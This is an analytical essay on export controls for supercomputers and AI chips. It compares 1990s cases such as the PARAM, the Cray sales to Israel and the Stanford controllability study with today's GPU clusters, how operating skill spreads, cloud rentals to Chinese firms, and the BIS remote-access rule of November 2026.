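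Milhollin had a point about cost and delay. The comparison of speeds also overstates the PARAM's performance, because programmers found it hard to get the full speed out of many small processors, and its makers still had more than a hundred software developers working on tools and applications in the mid-1990s. NCMRWF bought Crays in 2001, 2006 and 2017, so the home-made machine evidently did not end India's demand for American ones. But Washington had no say over what India did with a PARAM, and no American engineer would be there to notice if India used one in its nuclear programme or sold one to Iran.

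India could avoid the Safeguards Plan because the plan covered complete supercomputers, while the processors inside a PARAM were on open sale. Current US rules cover the AI processors themselves. A country that wants to follow India's example now needs AI chips that US rules can't block, and these are much harder to find than transputers were.

### The Cray sales to Israel

In November 1994 the United States approved the sale of several powerful computers to Israel. The most controversial were a Cray and an IBM machine, at about $2 million each. The Cray, rated at 5,225 Mtops, was to serve a network connecting Israel's leading universities. Officials knew that some of these universities had ties to Israel's nuclear and missile programmes, and in 1989 the US government had refused Cray a licence to sell to one of them, the Technion.

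The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that Cray said its staff would have access to the computer at all times and technical committees would oversee Israel's promise not to misuse it. A spokesman said that if someone ran a suspicious calculation, the US government would know and could ask Israel for a copy. But the company admitted that it would not watch the machine constantly and had no way to disable it if Israel diverted it.

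An American official who had opposed the sale called the conditions a "fig leaf". Israel was allowed to design aircraft on the machine, and even an expert would struggle to tell airflow calculations for an aircraft from those for a missile, let alone with enough confidence to support a diplomatic protest. The Wisconsin Project firmly opposed such sales, but Cray's own admissions support most of this criticism. Cray could enter the building and read the logs, but its only real sanction was to stop servicing the computer, which would also have ended Cray's access.

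The Energy Department eventually supported the Cray but voted against the smaller machines, which individual universities would keep in-house. Its officials reasoned that scientists working on a bomb would be less likely to get caught using a small private computer than a large one with many users and a supplier's staff coming and going.

### What made a computer controllable in 1995

By the mid-1990s ordinary commercial computers were catching up with supercomputers, and the Clinton administration wanted to know which machines it could still control. To answer this, Goodman and colleagues studied how companies made, sold and maintained the machines, and listed six characteristics that affect whether officials and suppliers can track a machine and watch its use.

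| Factor | Easier to control | Harder to control |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Large, with liquid cooling and special power supplies | Small enough for an ordinary room |
| Age | New, so the maker knows where it is | Two or three years old, with a second-hand market |
| Scalability | Only the supplier can enlarge it | The owner can add processors alone |
| Units in use | A dozen | Tens of thousands |
| Sales channel | The maker ships directly to the user | Resellers and other middlemen |
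| Entry price | Above about $500,000 | Within a university department's budget |

The study's discussion of scalability covers service staff, whom it calls the suppliers' "eyes and ears" because suppliers relied heavily on them to find out how customers were using the machines. If a customer had to call in the supplier to add processors, the supplier would learn that the computer had become more powerful, but a customer who could add them alone had no reason to tell anyone.

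Silicon Graphics' Challenge series was the study's main example of a machine that had escaped control. In 1994 one model cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the full 18. Upgrading such a machine generally meant turning it off, inserting circuit boards and restarting it. Owners of a rival machine, Cray's CS6400, could upgrade it without turning it off. Both companies were confident that they knew where nearly all of these machines were, but they could not know how many processors each one contained.

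The study also explains that export controls are supposed to leave a smuggler's customer worse off, partly by denying it the supplier's support and training. If a machine can run for years with little or no support, the customer avoids most of that penalty. By 1998, according to Reinsch, a declining share of exported high-performance computers came with a warranty or an established support relationship, so the government was also losing informants.

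From this, the study estimated that in mid-1995 the government could not control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. It projected that this limit would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Important military uses began at about 7,000 Mtops, so there was still a range in which controls were both possible and useful, but it was shrinking. In January 1996 the government began to let exporters sell machines without a licence to buyers in countries such as Russia and China, up to 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.

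By contrast, larger machines with hundreds or thousands of processors took considerable expertise to program, tune and administer, and enlarging one usually required a lot of help from the supplier. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *High Performance Computers*, a report on the controls in force during 1998, draws the same distinction. Officials expected diversion to become easier as computers needed less maintenance and support, but thought very large computers "remain controllable".

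### GAO's criticism and the reply

GAO reviewed the Stanford study and found no empirical evidence for its central claim, that computers below a certain speed were uncontrollable. The study argued that the cost of stopping leaks was no longer tolerable, but did not calculate that cost. Its thresholds were also vague. For instance, the number of machines at which tracking becomes difficult could be anything from about 200 to several thousand. The study was also supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with such computers, but it discussed only American military uses.

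On that last complaint, the study's principal author told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary data, and the study itself had recommended collecting it. Reinsch defended the evidence at the Senate hearing, saying the authors had a good deal of information on sales and competition that companies had not allowed them to publish. He also thought GAO had given the right answer to the wrong question. GAO had shown that no foreign company offered comparable machines to countries like China without restrictions, but Reinsch was concerned about American computers, thousands of which were already on sale around the world.

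GAO was right about the published argument, since nobody can check data that could not be published. The agency also asked for evidence that countries of concern had upgraded American machines beyond the legal limit, and the government had none. Upgrades may have been rare, or, as the study predicts, nobody may have been in a position to see them. The market forecast held up fairly well. By September 1998 companies had sold a few thousand computers rated between 5,000 and 10,000 Mtops, and an ordinary desktop PC, at about 400 Mtops, was twice as fast as the 1991 supercomputer threshold.

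The criticism does not extend to the follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), which GAO mentioned but did not evaluate. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded that controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. To address the problem of upgrades, they proposed licensing each computer according to the highest speed it could reach with upgrades, however few processors it shipped with. Their study became much of the basis for further major changes to US controls in 1999.

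### The six factors and today's AI clusters

The Stanford factors are a checklist rather than a tested theory, and GAO's complaint about vague thresholds still applies. But they are useful for comparing an AI cluster with the machines that governments succeeded or failed in controlling.

The newest hardware is easier to control because of its size. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, much like the supercomputers of the 1980s. A cluster of 10,000 such chips fills about 139 racks, which draw nearly 17 megawatts before counting the cooling plant. Few buildings can supply this much power, and those that can are hard to hide. Supermicro's units for cooling liquid-cooled racks in ordinary buildings weaken this advantage slightly. The older eight-GPU H100 servers are harder to control because they use air cooling and a smuggler can ship them one at a time for the buyer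 to assemble.

Some AI hardware is becoming old enough to be hard to control. Goodman and colleagues thought a computer became uncontrollable about two years after its maker first shipped it, when customers began to replace it and sell the old one. The H100 dates from 2022 and the GB200 rack from 2024, so both are at or past that limit. But the rule comes from a market in which companies quickly lost interest in old workstations. Owners of AI chips may keep them longer, which would leave fewer for the second-hand trade.

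In 1995 a buyer could import a small computer freely and add processors until it passed the threshold. US rules now set the threshold for each chip, so every restricted GPU needs a licence. This closes the loophole in law, but a company with a source of smuggled servers can still add them a few at a time, and the supplier doesn't visit when the cluster becomes large enough to train a leading model. The owner may still struggle to make all the servers work together, since even Lablup's 63-server cluster had five organisations running it. In this respect a training cluster is more like the large parallel machines of 1995 than a Silicon Graphics Challenge.

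The large number of units makes AI hardware harder to control. One cluster of 10,000 H100s contains 1,250 servers, about three times as many machines as Cray had worldwide in the early 1990s, and NVIDIA sells AI chips by the million. Suppliers in 1995 thought tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 machines and several thousand, so by that standard even a single large customer's servers can be difficult to track. Selling whole racks helps, since 139 racks are easier to count than 1,250 servers, as long as the racks stay intact.

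Cray sold its large machines directly and helped install them, so it knew where they were installed. NVIDIA's chips reach many customers through server builders and resellers, any of which may know more than NVIDIA does about where a machine went. Support contracts give NVIDIA some of this information, but not for diverted servers, because their buyers have no contract.

Price limits the number of buyers for large clusters much more than for single servers. At an assumed $300,000, an eight-GPU server costs less than the $500,000 at which Goodman and colleagues saw the market widen to university departments, and the gap is larger after inflation. The market for single servers is therefore large and hard to watch. But a cluster of 1,250 servers would cost $375 million, excluding the network and the building. Very few organisations can spend that much on computers, and intelligence agencies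 probably know most of them.

Dependence on the supplier is not one of the six factors, but it affects several of them and varies greatly with the type of machine. A liquid-cooled rack is closer to a Cray, while an air-cooled H100 server is closer to the workstations that escaped control. NVIDIA has made its Vera Rubin racks easier to repair, following the same commercial path as computer makers in the 1990s. If the Stanford analysis was right, this will make smuggled machines more useful to their buyers, even if no one intends that.

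Today's service staff are better placed than Cray's to monitor customers in some ways and worse placed in others. An engineer in another country can learn about a machine's faults from its diagnostic data without a visit, but a customer can more easily lie about a cluster's location and owner to someone on a screen than to someone in the room. Neither a remote engineer nor one on site can easily tell what a model is for. A company training a model to answer shoppers' questions and an army training one to plan operations may run much the same software on the same chips. Critics had a similar fear about Israel's Cray, that missile work on it would look like aircraft design.

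## The case that operating skill spreads too easily to control

On the opposite view, a determined operator could learn nearly everything that suppliers' engineers know. A smuggler has to bring in every chip separately, but one engineer who learns to fix a fault can teach any number of colleagues, and officials cannot take that knowledge back. In the earlier illustration, a cluster whose staff never improve loses 2% of its servers a month and has 62% left after two years. If the staff learn enough to halve the loss rate every six months, about 80% are left.

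Refusing service may even speed up learning. An operator who can't call NVIDIA about a rack that keeps failing has to work out the cause, which an operator with support has little reason to do. India similarly built the PARAM supercomputer when it could not easily buy a Cray. US export law also does not restrict most of the other ways skills spread. People take their skills to new jobs, companies publish their methods, and programmers put what they know into software that anyone can download.

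The argument is weaker if people can pass on the important skills only in person. Sociologists and arms-control scholars have debated this for fifty years, mostly in relation to lasers, bombs and centrifuges.

### Skills that people learned only from each other

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the classic study, traced how British physicists learned to build a new type of high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone from one.

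Some of the trouble was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article should prove you had done the work without enabling anyone else to do it. But the builders also did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold it close to the top electrode, while people with only a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. One laboratory gave up on machining its electrodes to the fine tolerances it thought necessary, but another filed its electrodes roughly to shape and a third used aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked.

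Both supporters and opponents of withholding engineers can fairly cite this study. Eighteen months after the first news of the laser, seven British laboratories had built or were building one. They needed contact with people who had the skill, but they got it through visits and phone calls, which are very hard for a government to stop.

Personal contact mattered again in a later case. According to Cardiff University, Western physicists could not match a Russian group's measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating until a Glasgow group visited Moscow and one of the Russians visited Glasgow. The Russians' techniques included hanging the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat. Collins (2001) suggests in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that a small addition to written reports could help others repeat such results, so some knowledge that seems tacit may just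 not have been written down.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) took the idea further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that if a generation passed without anyone designing nuclear weapons, the skill would die with the people who had it, and later designers would have to reinvent much of it. Their evidence, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, came partly from interviews at the two American weapons laboratories. New designers with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful. The United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and one of them had tried and failed to write a classified textbook of the craft.

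The history of the atomic bomb seems at first to support the same conclusion. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it.

Two things weaken this evidence. The designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests when they stressed how much their judgement depended on testing, and MacKenzie and Spinardi advise some scepticism. More seriously, every foreign programme's first test seems to have worked, even though most of the teams had little personal contact with anyone who had built a bomb. Britain and France each took about five years from the start of development, and China about nine. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their thesis. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot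 about the atomic bomb?*, they also allow that a state willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. The need for tacit knowledge therefore seems to have delayed capable states by some years without stopping any of them.

### Kemp's centrifuges

The best argument that operating skill spreads too easily to control comes from uranium enrichment. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the isotope that weapons need. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined how twenty countries developed centrifuges and concluded that nearly all states can now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. He and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the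 International Atomic Energy Agency, notes that thirteen of the twenty countries developed centrifuges without outside help.

A blog post, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run off one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million.

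Kemp does not think every state would succeed. He told MIT News in *3 Questions* that a state still has to know how to run a research programme, and that Libya and possibly Iraq were held back by their own institutions. According to Jenkins, Kemp also accepts that controls make the work more laborious and can keep a state from building high-performance machines.

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery is more optimistic about controls. His main example is the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Montgomery points out that, by Kemp's own figures, Pakistan needed six years to get the stolen design working,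 while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves needed an average of two.

Montgomery is right that documents without people can mislead, but the comparison also supports Kemp, because the countries that started with something simple and learned by doing were three times as fast. Pakistan's machine was also much more complex, so the theft does not explain the whole difference. Making its own machines also helps a state avoid controls, because it leaves intelligence agencies no network like Khan's to watch. Western agencies penetrated that network and followed its parts to Libya.

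### What makes a skill easy to recreate

The bomb and the basic centrifuge differ in how quickly engineers discover a mistake, how serious its consequences are, and how much of the necessary knowledge is written down.

| Technology | When a mistake shows | What it costs | What is written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Often only in a full test, which destroys the instruments | A very expensive test | The physics, but little of the designers' judgement |
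| Basic centrifuge | When someone spins it | Usually one machine | Most of what a builder needs |
| Gas laser of 1970 | When someone switches it on | Weeks or months of work | Articles that omitted essential details |
| Training cluster | Within seconds to hours, mostly | Idle chips and some lost progress | Manuals, research papers and source code, with gaps |

Since the United States stopped nuclear testing, its weapons laboratories have had even less feedback. Gusterson (2005) describes them trying to train new scientists to maintain devices that they cannot test. Staff who run AI clusters, by contrast, get frequent feedback. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) cites Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when it trained on some 16,000 GPUs, which gives staff nearly nine chances a day to practise. Their mistakes also cost comparatively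 little. If 9,600 GPUs stand idle for ten minutes, at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the operator loses about $3,200.

Fast feedback helps most when it shows where the fault is. Laser builders, too, learned of failures quickly and cheaply, but one British group gave up on what looked like an exact copy of a working laser because they could not tell why it did not work.

Clusters do fairly well on that test. Wan and colleagues counted incidents in about 778,000 training jobs over three months. Most were explicit failures, which come with an error message or some other clear sign. But in about one in nine, a job froze, slowed down or produced corrupted numbers without any clear cause. Engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one freeze by hand, and needed more than eight hours of testing to find GPUs that were silently making arithmetic errors.

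Cluster operators can replace a suspect machine without understanding what is wrong with it, an option laser builders lacked. When one ByteDance training job froze, software compared what the programs on each machine were doing, removed six machines that looked different and restarted the job on spares. Training had already resumed by the time engineers found, after several more days of tests, that two of the six had defective GPUs. Spare hardware can therefore replace some diagnostic skill, though this suits a company with thousands of chips better than a smuggler's customer with few to spare.

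The skill required also depends heavily on how well the target needs the technology to work. Kemp's argument is about basic centrifuges, and even weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that large, simple bombs leave room for error. An operator that only needs its cluster to complete a training run can manage with much less skill than one that needs to match the best American clusters. Withholding expertise is therefore more likely to reduce performance than to prevent training.

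### What Chinese companies have published

Chinese companies have described their large clusters in some detail. In February 2024, ByteDance and Peking University published *MegaScale*, which describes a system that trained a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on 12,288 GPUs. The system reached a model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) of 55.2%.

MFU is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives the formula:

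MFU = (tokens processed per second × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), plus a smaller amount that grows with the length of the text. A model of MegaScale's size therefore needs about a trillion operations per token. Operators know these numbers, so they can measure their own performance without asking a supplier.

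MegaScale's MFU was 1.34 times what ByteDance got from Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's freely available training software, which implies an MFU of about 41% for Megatron-LM. A team that only downloaded Megatron-LM might get about three-quarters of the performance that ByteDance's specialists got from MegaScale. That estimate is probably too high for a newcomer, because the same specialists ran both systems.

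DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, published its own account six months later. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100 GPUs, in a version that plugs into an ordinary server instead of NVIDIA's specialised design. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own file system, communication software and tools for handling faults. They report that the cluster achieves about 80% of the performance of NVIDIA's own A100 system, uses less than 60% of the power and costs about half as much to build. They hoped others would use the paper as a reference for building similar clusters.

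DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA had weakened to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company fitted the model to the hardware's limits. For example, it stored numbers in an 8-bit format, which halves the memory the model's parameters need compared with the usual 16 bits, and connected the machines through two layers of switches instead of the usual three. Export controls may have contributed to this efficiency, but any small company that competes with much richer ones has good reason to save money.

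The fullest account of daily operation is from Wan and colleagues, whose system had been in use at ByteDance for more than a year. In a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, useful training took up as much as 97% of the time. The system works through a series of increasingly expensive steps:

- Software checks the network, GPUs and operating system every few seconds and removes any machine with an obvious fault.
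- If the cause is unclear, training stops while the system runs tests and removes any machine that fails them.
- If the machines pass, the system assumes that the problem was temporary and restarts the job.
- If the job fails again, the system goes back to an earlier version of the training code, in case a recent change was to blame.
- If that fails too, it divides the machines into groups, runs a smaller version of the job on each, then regroups them and repeats the test.

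The last step finds the faulty machine by testing the machines in groups, then regrouping them and testing again. Suppose there are 24 machines in six groups of four, and one machine is faulty. One group fails in each round, and the faulty machine is the only one in both failing groups.

Across 19 large jobs, removing a flagged machine solved about a third of the failures and restarting solved 23%, while the more elaborate grouping test was necessary for only 1.23%. Another ByteDance team or a competitor could learn most of this from the paper.

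The paper also gives some reason to doubt that the manufacturer is the best source of help. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of silent arithmetic errors in ByteDance's clusters, so ByteDance wrote its own tests. On one occasion the tool slowed training by removing a limit that engineers had set on the chips' clock speed. Wan and colleagues also traced 92 ambiguous incidents in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs and found that 47 came from ByteDance's own code or settings rather than the hardware. A supplier's field engineer could usually do little to help with those.

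### Open software and people who change jobs

Much of the software for running a cluster is free. ByteDance built its system on Kubernetes to manage the machines and PyTorch to train the model, and used open-source tools to see where a frozen program had stopped. Its engineers added roughly 40,000 lines of their own code, a manageable project for a good team. A newcomer can also learn from a handbook, in a minute, how to avoid a mistake that could waste months of computing time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that placing a job on randomly chosen machines in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower, and tells readers to ask for neighbouring machines instead.

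People carry skills that can't be fully captured in software and handbooks. In Collins's laser study, four of the twelve links through which laboratories learned to build the laser involved someone moving for a long period. Good figures on how often cluster engineers change employers or countries are hard to find, but universities are one likely route for their skills to spread. Three of the 2025 ByteDance paper's 35 authors, including the lead author, were at the University of Hong Kong, and Peking University took part in MegaScale. Researchers who help debug a run on thousands of GPUs can later take that experience to any company that hires them.

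US law can do little to stop skilled workers from changing jobs within China. It has no authority over an engineer who leaves ByteDance for another firm in Beijing, or over a Chinese factory that hires a foreign toolmaker's former employees.

Rivalry may slow the spread of operating skill more than the law does. Collins found that British universities hardly helped each other with the laser, even after he told them who else was working on it, because they saw each other as competitors. One of them could have saved about six months and £2,000 by asking a neighbour how to make the electrodes. The most generous laboratory was a large government one that had little to fear from the others. Chinese AI companies also compete fiercely, but their government could presumably require them to help a military laboratory.

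### AI agents as operators

An operator that can't hire experienced engineers may soon be able to use AI agents for part of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how much of the company's own research effort now comes from agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* gives the figure as 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, the agents had still contributed less than the staff. The median researcher who used coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them at list prices, or about $150,000 over a working year of 250 days, roughly an engineer's salary.

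Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls the agents' contribution research output, but what was measured is effort, which may produce nothing useful. The measure also covers OpenAI's whole research organisation, so it does not show how well agents can keep a cluster running.

Without an AI agent, an operator needs experienced staff at all hours to watch a training run for signs of trouble. An agent that did this reliably could let a small team look after a much larger cluster. But OpenAI's agents work on systems that some of the world's most experienced engineers built and can repair, and the agents might do worse for an operator without such engineers. An inexperienced operator would also find it harder to spot an agent's mistakes.

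Even a perfect agent could not reseat a cable or make a spare part. Agents are better substitutes for suppliers' remote support, which already makes up most of the help NVIDIA gives after installation. They would also be hard to withhold, because DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish models that an operator can run on its own machines. Those models may perform worse than OpenAI's, but language models have been helping with such work for some time. Wan and colleagues mention an earlier system, from another group, in which a language model read error logs to help find faults.

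### What the papers leave out

Defenders of controls reply that companies publish what suits them. The Canadian laser builders disclosed only enough to get the credit, and AI companies have much more money at stake. Wan and colleagues mention that ByteDance replaced a standard part of Kubernetes with an internal metadata system and used its own scheduler, but do not explain how either works. They also report the results of finished work, so readers cannot see most of the failed attempts.

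It is uncertain how much the missing details matter, but the ByteDance runs give some indication. The engineers began each run with a simple version of the training code and improved it as they went. By the end, one model was training 1.25 times as efficiently as at the start and the other 1.58 times. Without those improvements, the run with the larger gain would have done about 37% less useful work on the same chips. That is a substantial loss, but ByteDance's staff achieved the gain within a one-month job.

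Published knowledge also goes out of date. Wan and colleagues found that diagnostic tools often lag behind new GPUs, so operators must rely more on their own methods when they first install a new generation. A paper about eight-GPU servers helps only so much with a liquid-cooled rack of 72 chips. It may help even less with another maker's chips, as DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei chips suggests. Withholding engineers would therefore probably hurt most in the first months after a new machine appears.

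Very few teams have run the largest clusters. Zhao and colleagues name Alibaba, ByteDance, Google, xAI and Meta as companies with tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. Their list is incomplete, but a full one would still be short. The Chinese papers describe clusters of about 2,000 to 16,000 GPUs. At ten times that size, failures are more frequent and new kinds of fault appear, and nobody can practise handling them on a small machine.

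This reply is persuasive for a country or company new to large-scale training, but much less so for China as a whole, because two of the five companies on that list are Chinese and already employ people with the scarce skills. American suppliers could refuse to help another Chinese operator, but they could not stop ByteDance's engineers from helping. China's experience at the largest scale depends more on the supply of chips, since engineers can learn to run a cluster of 100,000 GPUs only if they have access to one.

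## The case for controlling who operates the cluster and who may log in

If engineers can learn to run the largest clusters only by working on one, a government can try to control who uses such clusters. Supporters of this approach accept that foreign companies will use advanced chips and that operating skills will spread. They want the chips to stay in data centres whose operators obey the law of the United States or a friendly state, with customers logging in remotely instead of owning the hardware.

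Advocates of these controls argue that nobody can recall a chip. A government can refuse a sale, but after delivery it has only slow tools, such as withholding repairs and parts. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, December 2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants a tag on every exported chip to show officials which country it is in. A tag might expose a smuggled server in Shenzhen, but the server would keep working. A data centre operator, by contrast, can cut a customer off at any time by closing its account.

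### What an operator can do that a seller cannot

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 H100s for six months. Before signing, the operator can ask who owns the company and who will log in, and check the answers against company registers and payment details. Once the rental starts, the operator can see how many chips the customer is using and when. A large training job is fairly easy to spot because it keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Serving a finished model to the public usually looks different because the load rises and falls with users' waking hours.

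If the operator then discovers that the real customer is a Chinese military laboratory, it can close the account the same day. The laboratory immediately loses access to all 2,000 chips and any saved progress it has not copied elsewhere. Withholding servicing works much more slowly because the machines fail only a few at a time.

Renting also limits how much the customer learns about running a cluster. The operator's staff install racks, replace parts and learn which faults recur. The customer's engineers still learn to write and debug training software, which is a large part of the job, but they get little practice with the hardware.

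Operators can't always tell what their customers are doing, though. Cray's staff could not reliably distinguish missile calculations from aircraft design on Israel's computer, and a cloud company has the same trouble with AI workloads. The company also earns money from the customers it is supposed to police. Nor can an operator recall a finished model, just as NVIDIA cannot recall a chip. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it fits on an ordinary hard drive. If an operator learns what a customer was training only after the run has ended, it can only prevent future runs.

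### American operators in the Gulf

The most ambitious overseas project of this kind is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. A gigawatt could power about 8,300 GB200 racks, or 600,000 chips, if none of it were used for cooling. In 1986, India had objected on sovereignty grounds to Americans operating a single Cray supercomputer. The UAE presumably accepted American operators more readily because it wanted far more chips than the US government would otherwise have let it have.

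American policy on the UAE has since become looser than that project suggests. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that on July 10, 2026, the bureau approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without individual licences. It cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion, and the UAE reaffirmed a promise to match its own projects with investment in American data centres. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chips going to the UAE need a licence unless every party to the transaction has this approval.

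BIS now mainly controls who may hold chips in the UAE, and the approved list includes the Emirati state. An approved Emirati body could apparently buy a cluster and run it with its own staff. Particular projects have Americans operating the cluster, but the general rule does not require this.

Suppose a dispute broke out and the American companies called their staff home. Before leaving, they could close customers' accounts, wipe their software and destroy the encryption keys for stored data. But the building, power supply and chips would remain. The host government could send in technicians to reset the management controllers and install free software such as Kubernetes and PyTorch, using NVIDIA's published manuals. The local firm that built the site would already understand its power and cooling. A rich government could also hire engineers who have run large clusters elsewhere, including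 in China. A restart seems more likely to take months than years, but this is a guess. The cluster would then start to lose machines that nobody on site could repair, though a site this large holds many spare parts.

The best protection against a seizure is the host government's desire for future chips. NVIDIA releases a new generation about once a year, and a government that seized a cluster could expect no more American deliveries, so it would be left with ageing machines. This prospect deters a government that plans to keep building clusters, but does little to deter one that expects Washington to cut it off anyway or needs a large cluster only for a single urgent project.

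A host government can also interfere without seizing anything. It could order the operator to accept a customer or hand over a customer's data, and local staff who refused might go to prison. An American company in Abu Dhabi answers to both the American and Emirati governments, but only the Emirati government can send police to the building. A data centre in Texas doesn't face these risks, so supporters of operator control have good reason to prefer that foreign customers rent there.

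### How renting weakened the chip controls

BIS ruled in October 2023 that sending advanced chips to a third country required a licence if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule did not expressly mention renting. A Chinese company could not lawfully buy the best chips, even for a subsidiary abroad, but it seemed able to rent them from another owner. When BIS announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also set aside restrictions on AI models that would have limited such rentals.

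Southeast Asia's imports of AI chips jumped in the early 2020s, as BIS tightened its controls on sales to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the world's top ten importers. The National Law Review's lawyers attribute this mainly to data centres built to serve China, and partly to smuggling. Import figures don't distinguish chips for those data centres from smuggled chips, and some of the chips must serve local customers, but the lawyers' explanation is plausible because these economies are small relative to their chip imports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise describes renting computing power as a "path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips.

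One case shows how little a renter has to bring. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which would take about 74 days to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with NVIDIA chips in a Malaysian data centre, where the engineers planned to train a model to take home. The data centre's staff kept the servers running. If each server had eight H100 GPUs, the company had the use of about 2,400 chips that it could not have imported.

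By the time the government acted, NVIDIA had begun to restrict whom its customers could serve. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in early November 2026 the company told data-centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from outside China. Under that limit, an operator with 20,000 H100s could still have rented 9,800 of them to Chinese companies, which is enough to train a very large model.

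A rule on remote access does nothing about restricted chips that are already in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary. At a GB200 rack's power draw, that would be about 900,000 chips. The summary does not explain how SemiAnalysis arrived at the figure, so the figure should be treated with caution, but even a third as many chips would be enough for several leading clusters.

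### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS published a rule on renting computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips or servers now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give companies based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The requirement applies anywhere outside the United States, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

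This is formally still a control on moving hardware, but BIS extends it to installed machines by treating a change of use as a transfer. For example, a Thai operator might have bought 5,000 H100s to serve Japanese customers. If those customers leave in 2027 and a company from Shenzhen asks to use 1,000 of the chips, the operator needs a licence before it can agree, even though the chips stay where they are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this holds even if the operator had no part in the original sale.

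An operator also cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres". These are sites that share resources and balance work as a single whole, and a digital connection is enough to link them.

Sellers have to check their buyers' customers too. A server builder that supplies a data centre in Johor is supposed to obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in China indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. According to Jones Day, sellers who do not need a licence must still warn buyers that those buyers will need one if they later serve Chinese companies above the threshold. Holland & Knight point out that the checks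 also cover the work done on the chips, so it counts if a Dutch company rents them to train a model for a Chinese one.

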